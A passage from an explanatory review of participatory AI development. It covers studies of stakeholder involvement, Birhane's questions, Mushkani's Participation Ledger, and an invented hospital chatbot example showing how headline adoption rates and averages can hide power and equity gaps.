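Outside AI research, *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) applied the same scale to 59 papers that imagined future technologies, and put 21 at the consult level, 13 at include and 17 at collaborate. These papers were spread more evenly across the levels, but helping researchers write a story about a future technology does not give participants control over a real one.

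The evidence from companies is less encouraging. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, which recommended involving people for reasons such as sharing power, foreseeing risks and allowing public scrutiny. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten, and found that companies mostly involved people to serve customers better or to comply with rules. Most of the 130 came from a paid survey platform, so they represent the industry only roughly. But the result fits earlier interviews by Groves and colleagues, whose interviewees also felt pressure to justify such work commercially.

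None of these newer reviews applies the 2023 method to a new set of papers, so they can't establish a trend. They show that strong participation exists but give little reason to think it has become normal.

Most of them also count only the people a project set out to involve, so they miss people connected to the system only indirectly. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed 12 such people, including data workers, activists and developers. They propose a ladder with three rungs: being informed, being able to consent or refuse, and being able to shape the outcome. Each rung depends on the one below. A forum user who clicked "accept" on terms of service that never mentioned AI was not informed, so her click doesn't count as consent.

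### Tools for evaluators

Birhane and colleagues suggest 17 questions for teams planning a participatory project. Some are about trust, power differences among participants, and what participants will own at the end. Others are about whether people can question the product's existence, reopen earlier decisions, or have the team collect its data again.

An evaluator can check some of the answers against a project's timetable. If a team bought its data before the first meeting and has no money to replace it, participants can't change where the data comes from. For other questions, such as how participants experience the process, the evaluator has to ask the participants.

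The 17 questions are meant to prompt reflection, so they produce no score. Birhane and colleagues say the list is not exhaustive. The list covers influence much better than equity. None of the questions is about how the finished system's benefits and errors fall on different groups, so a team could answer all 17 well without knowing whether its system was fair.

Partnership on AI's *Guiding Principles for Ethical Participatory Engagement* sets out four principles:

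- Treat all participation as work, with consent and compensation.
- Deal with differences in power between developers and the public, including those with historical causes.
- Look for ways to involve people at every stage. If a team has no input at some stage, it should consider what problems might follow.
- Connect inclusion to other principles, such as transparency. Publishing technical documents does little good if the people affected can't understand them.

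These principles are useful for planning but hard to use as measures. Two evaluators could easily disagree about whether a project had dealt with differences in power.

A more detailed tool comes from Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*. His Participation Ledger is a structured record that links what people contribute to what developers change. He illustrates it with an imagined city consultation that uses an AI image generator:

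1. Participants notice that pictures of a waterfront promenade lack a continuous path for wheelchairs. A facilitator records this contribution, along with the terms of consent, privacy and payment.
2. Developers change the system's instructions and output rules, and link the change to the contribution.
3. They add a test, which consists of a fixed set of prompts and a scoring guide written by participants.
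4. They run the test on every new version. The first version passes, but a later update fails.
5. A steward, who acts for the community, issues a "capability voucher" that pauses image generation until the developers fix the problem.
6. The people behind the test receive a credit for catching the fault, which the organisation can convert into payment.

The third and fourth steps are the most valuable. Without them, developers might fix a problem after a workshop, then reintroduce it by accident a year later, when nobody from the workshop is there to notice. A repeated test makes it more likely that the participants' influence will last.

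The ledger records why developers say they made a change, which doesn't prove that the participants caused it. Digital fingerprints can reveal later tampering, but not a complaint that nobody entered. A voucher works only if the organisation has agreed to honour it.

Mushkani has not yet reported using the ledger in a working public service. He compared its requirements with the published documents of four urban AI projects, at least three of which he had worked on. Three of the four gave details of recruitment, but only one gave details of payment, and none fully linked contributions to changes. He also checked that sample entries fitted the ledger's data format. These checks show that useful information is often missing and that the ledger can store it, but not that using the ledger gives people more influence.

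### An invented example: a hospital chatbot

Suppose a hospital plans a chatbot that reminds patients of their appointments and lets them rebook. Sixty patients attend workshops and make 40 requests. The hospital adopts 30 and announces that it acted on 75% of patients' requests.

| Subject of the request | Made | Adopted | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 28 | 28 | 100% |
| Data and errors | 7 | 2 | 29% |
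| Whether to deploy the chatbot | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| All requests | 40 | 30 | 75% |

The 75% is accurate but misleading, because it gives every request the same weight. Replacing "outpatient attendance" with "appointment" counts as much as deciding not to launch the chatbot. The hospital adopted two (17%) of the 12 requests that weren't about wording. It could also raise its overall rate to 88% (70 out of 80), without giving patients any more power, by collecting another 40 requests about wording and adopting them all.

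The patients had no visible influence on deployment. An evaluator should find out when the hospital signed the contract. If it signed before the first workshop, the patients probably never had a chance to change the decision. If it signed afterwards, managers may have considered the five requests and rejected them for good reasons, which they should be able to produce.

The hospital also did badly on inclusion. Non-native speakers of the local language make up 30% of its patients but only 10% of the participants (6 of 60). A representative group would have included 18.

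This makes problems easier to miss. Suppose one in ten non-native speakers misreads the way the chatbot writes dates. If the six were chosen at random from non-native speakers, the chance that none of them had this problem would be 0.9⁶, or 53%. With 18 people, it would be 0.9¹⁸, or 15%. Including more people would still not guarantee that the hospital listened to them, so the evaluator should also ask whether it provided interpreters and how it responded to what the six said.

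To measure equity, the hospital compares missed appointments before and after the launch:

| Patients | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 12% | 8% | Down 4 points |
| Others | 20% | 19% | Down 1 point |
| Gap | 8 points | 11 points | Up 3 points |

If each group's share of appointments matches its share of patients, 700 of every 1,000 appointments would be for native speakers and 300 for others. Missed appointments would fall from 84 to 56 in the first group and from 60 to 57 in the second. The hospital's overall rate would fall from 14.4% to 11.3%, but native speakers would account for 28 of the 31 appointments saved.

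Most of the improvement went to native speakers, who already missed fewer appointments, though neither group is worse off on this measure. Some people would accept a wider gap if everyone gained something, while others would want the hospital to help non-native speakers first. The hospital can't have that discussion if it publishes only the average, because the average doesn't show the gap.

The comparison also can't prove that the chatbot caused the changes. The hospital might have improved its bus service in the same month, for example. Comparing clinics with and without the chatbot would help. So would including more appointments, because a fall from 60 to 57 could easily be chance. It is reasonable to suspect that the gap grew because so few non-native speakers took part, and to investigate this, but the figures don't show it.

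A ledger would add detail that the adoption rate leaves out. Suppose one of the two adopted requests about errors came from a man whose appointment the chatbot cancelled after he wrote "I can't come early." Developers could fix the fault, write a test from 50 similar messages in imperfect English, and run it after every update. His request might then help non-native speakers more than all 28 wording changes.

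### What the figures miss

Some benefits of participation are hard to count, and a tally of working systems would miss them. Three of the five researchers whom Kim and colleagues interviewed had built tools that their partner organisations no longer used, but partners in such projects had gained other benefits, including funding, better ways of collecting data and more credibility with governments. Evaluators can ask participants what they gained, but should report the answers separately from the system's effects on everyone else, because sixty patients may learn a lot about AI at a workshop without improving the chatbot for people who weren't there.

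Measures also encourage box-ticking. Mushkani acknowledges that organisations might focus on filling in the ledger instead of sharing power, and that people might submit poor tests to earn credits. He recommends independent oversight and a review of the quality of participation. The hospital could also choose its measures before the workshops and publish the requests it rejected, with reasons. Publishing the five rejected requests about deployment alongside the 75% would have made that figure harder to advertise, though none of these steps makes gaming impossible.

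A small charity may not have the staff to keep a detailed ledger, and a patient may not want a permanent record of her complaint about the hospital that treats her. Mushkani's design allows pseudonyms and restricted access, though these can make the record harder for outsiders to check.

People can also influence a decision without visibly changing anything. For example, a manager might drop a plan to close the telephone booking line after hearing how many patients depend on it, and a list of changes would miss this. Such a list can also overstate participants' influence, because the hospital may have been planning some of the 28 wording changes anyway. Asking managers to write down their plans before the workshops would help with both problems, because an evaluator could then compare those plans with the final decisions.

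More control is not always better. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* does not treat ownership as the right goal for every project, and one interviewee pointed out that people who helped make every decision would have no time for the rest of their lives. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same project, asked when extra participation starts to bring diminishing returns.

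Sixty patients should not be able to make the hospital's chatbot give medical advice that doctors consider unsafe, and the hospital's other patients did not choose them as representatives. A sensible arrangement might let patients decide the wording, have patients and clinicians decide together which errors are acceptable, and require the hospital's board to answer patients' objections in public before it approves the launch.

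An organisation could use the same argument as an excuse to keep every important decision for itself. The argument is more credible if the organisation says in advance which decisions are open, how much power participants will have over each, and why the rest are closed. If the hospital had promised patients a say only over wording, it would have kept its promise, but it still could not use the 75% to suggest that patients had agreed to the chatbot.
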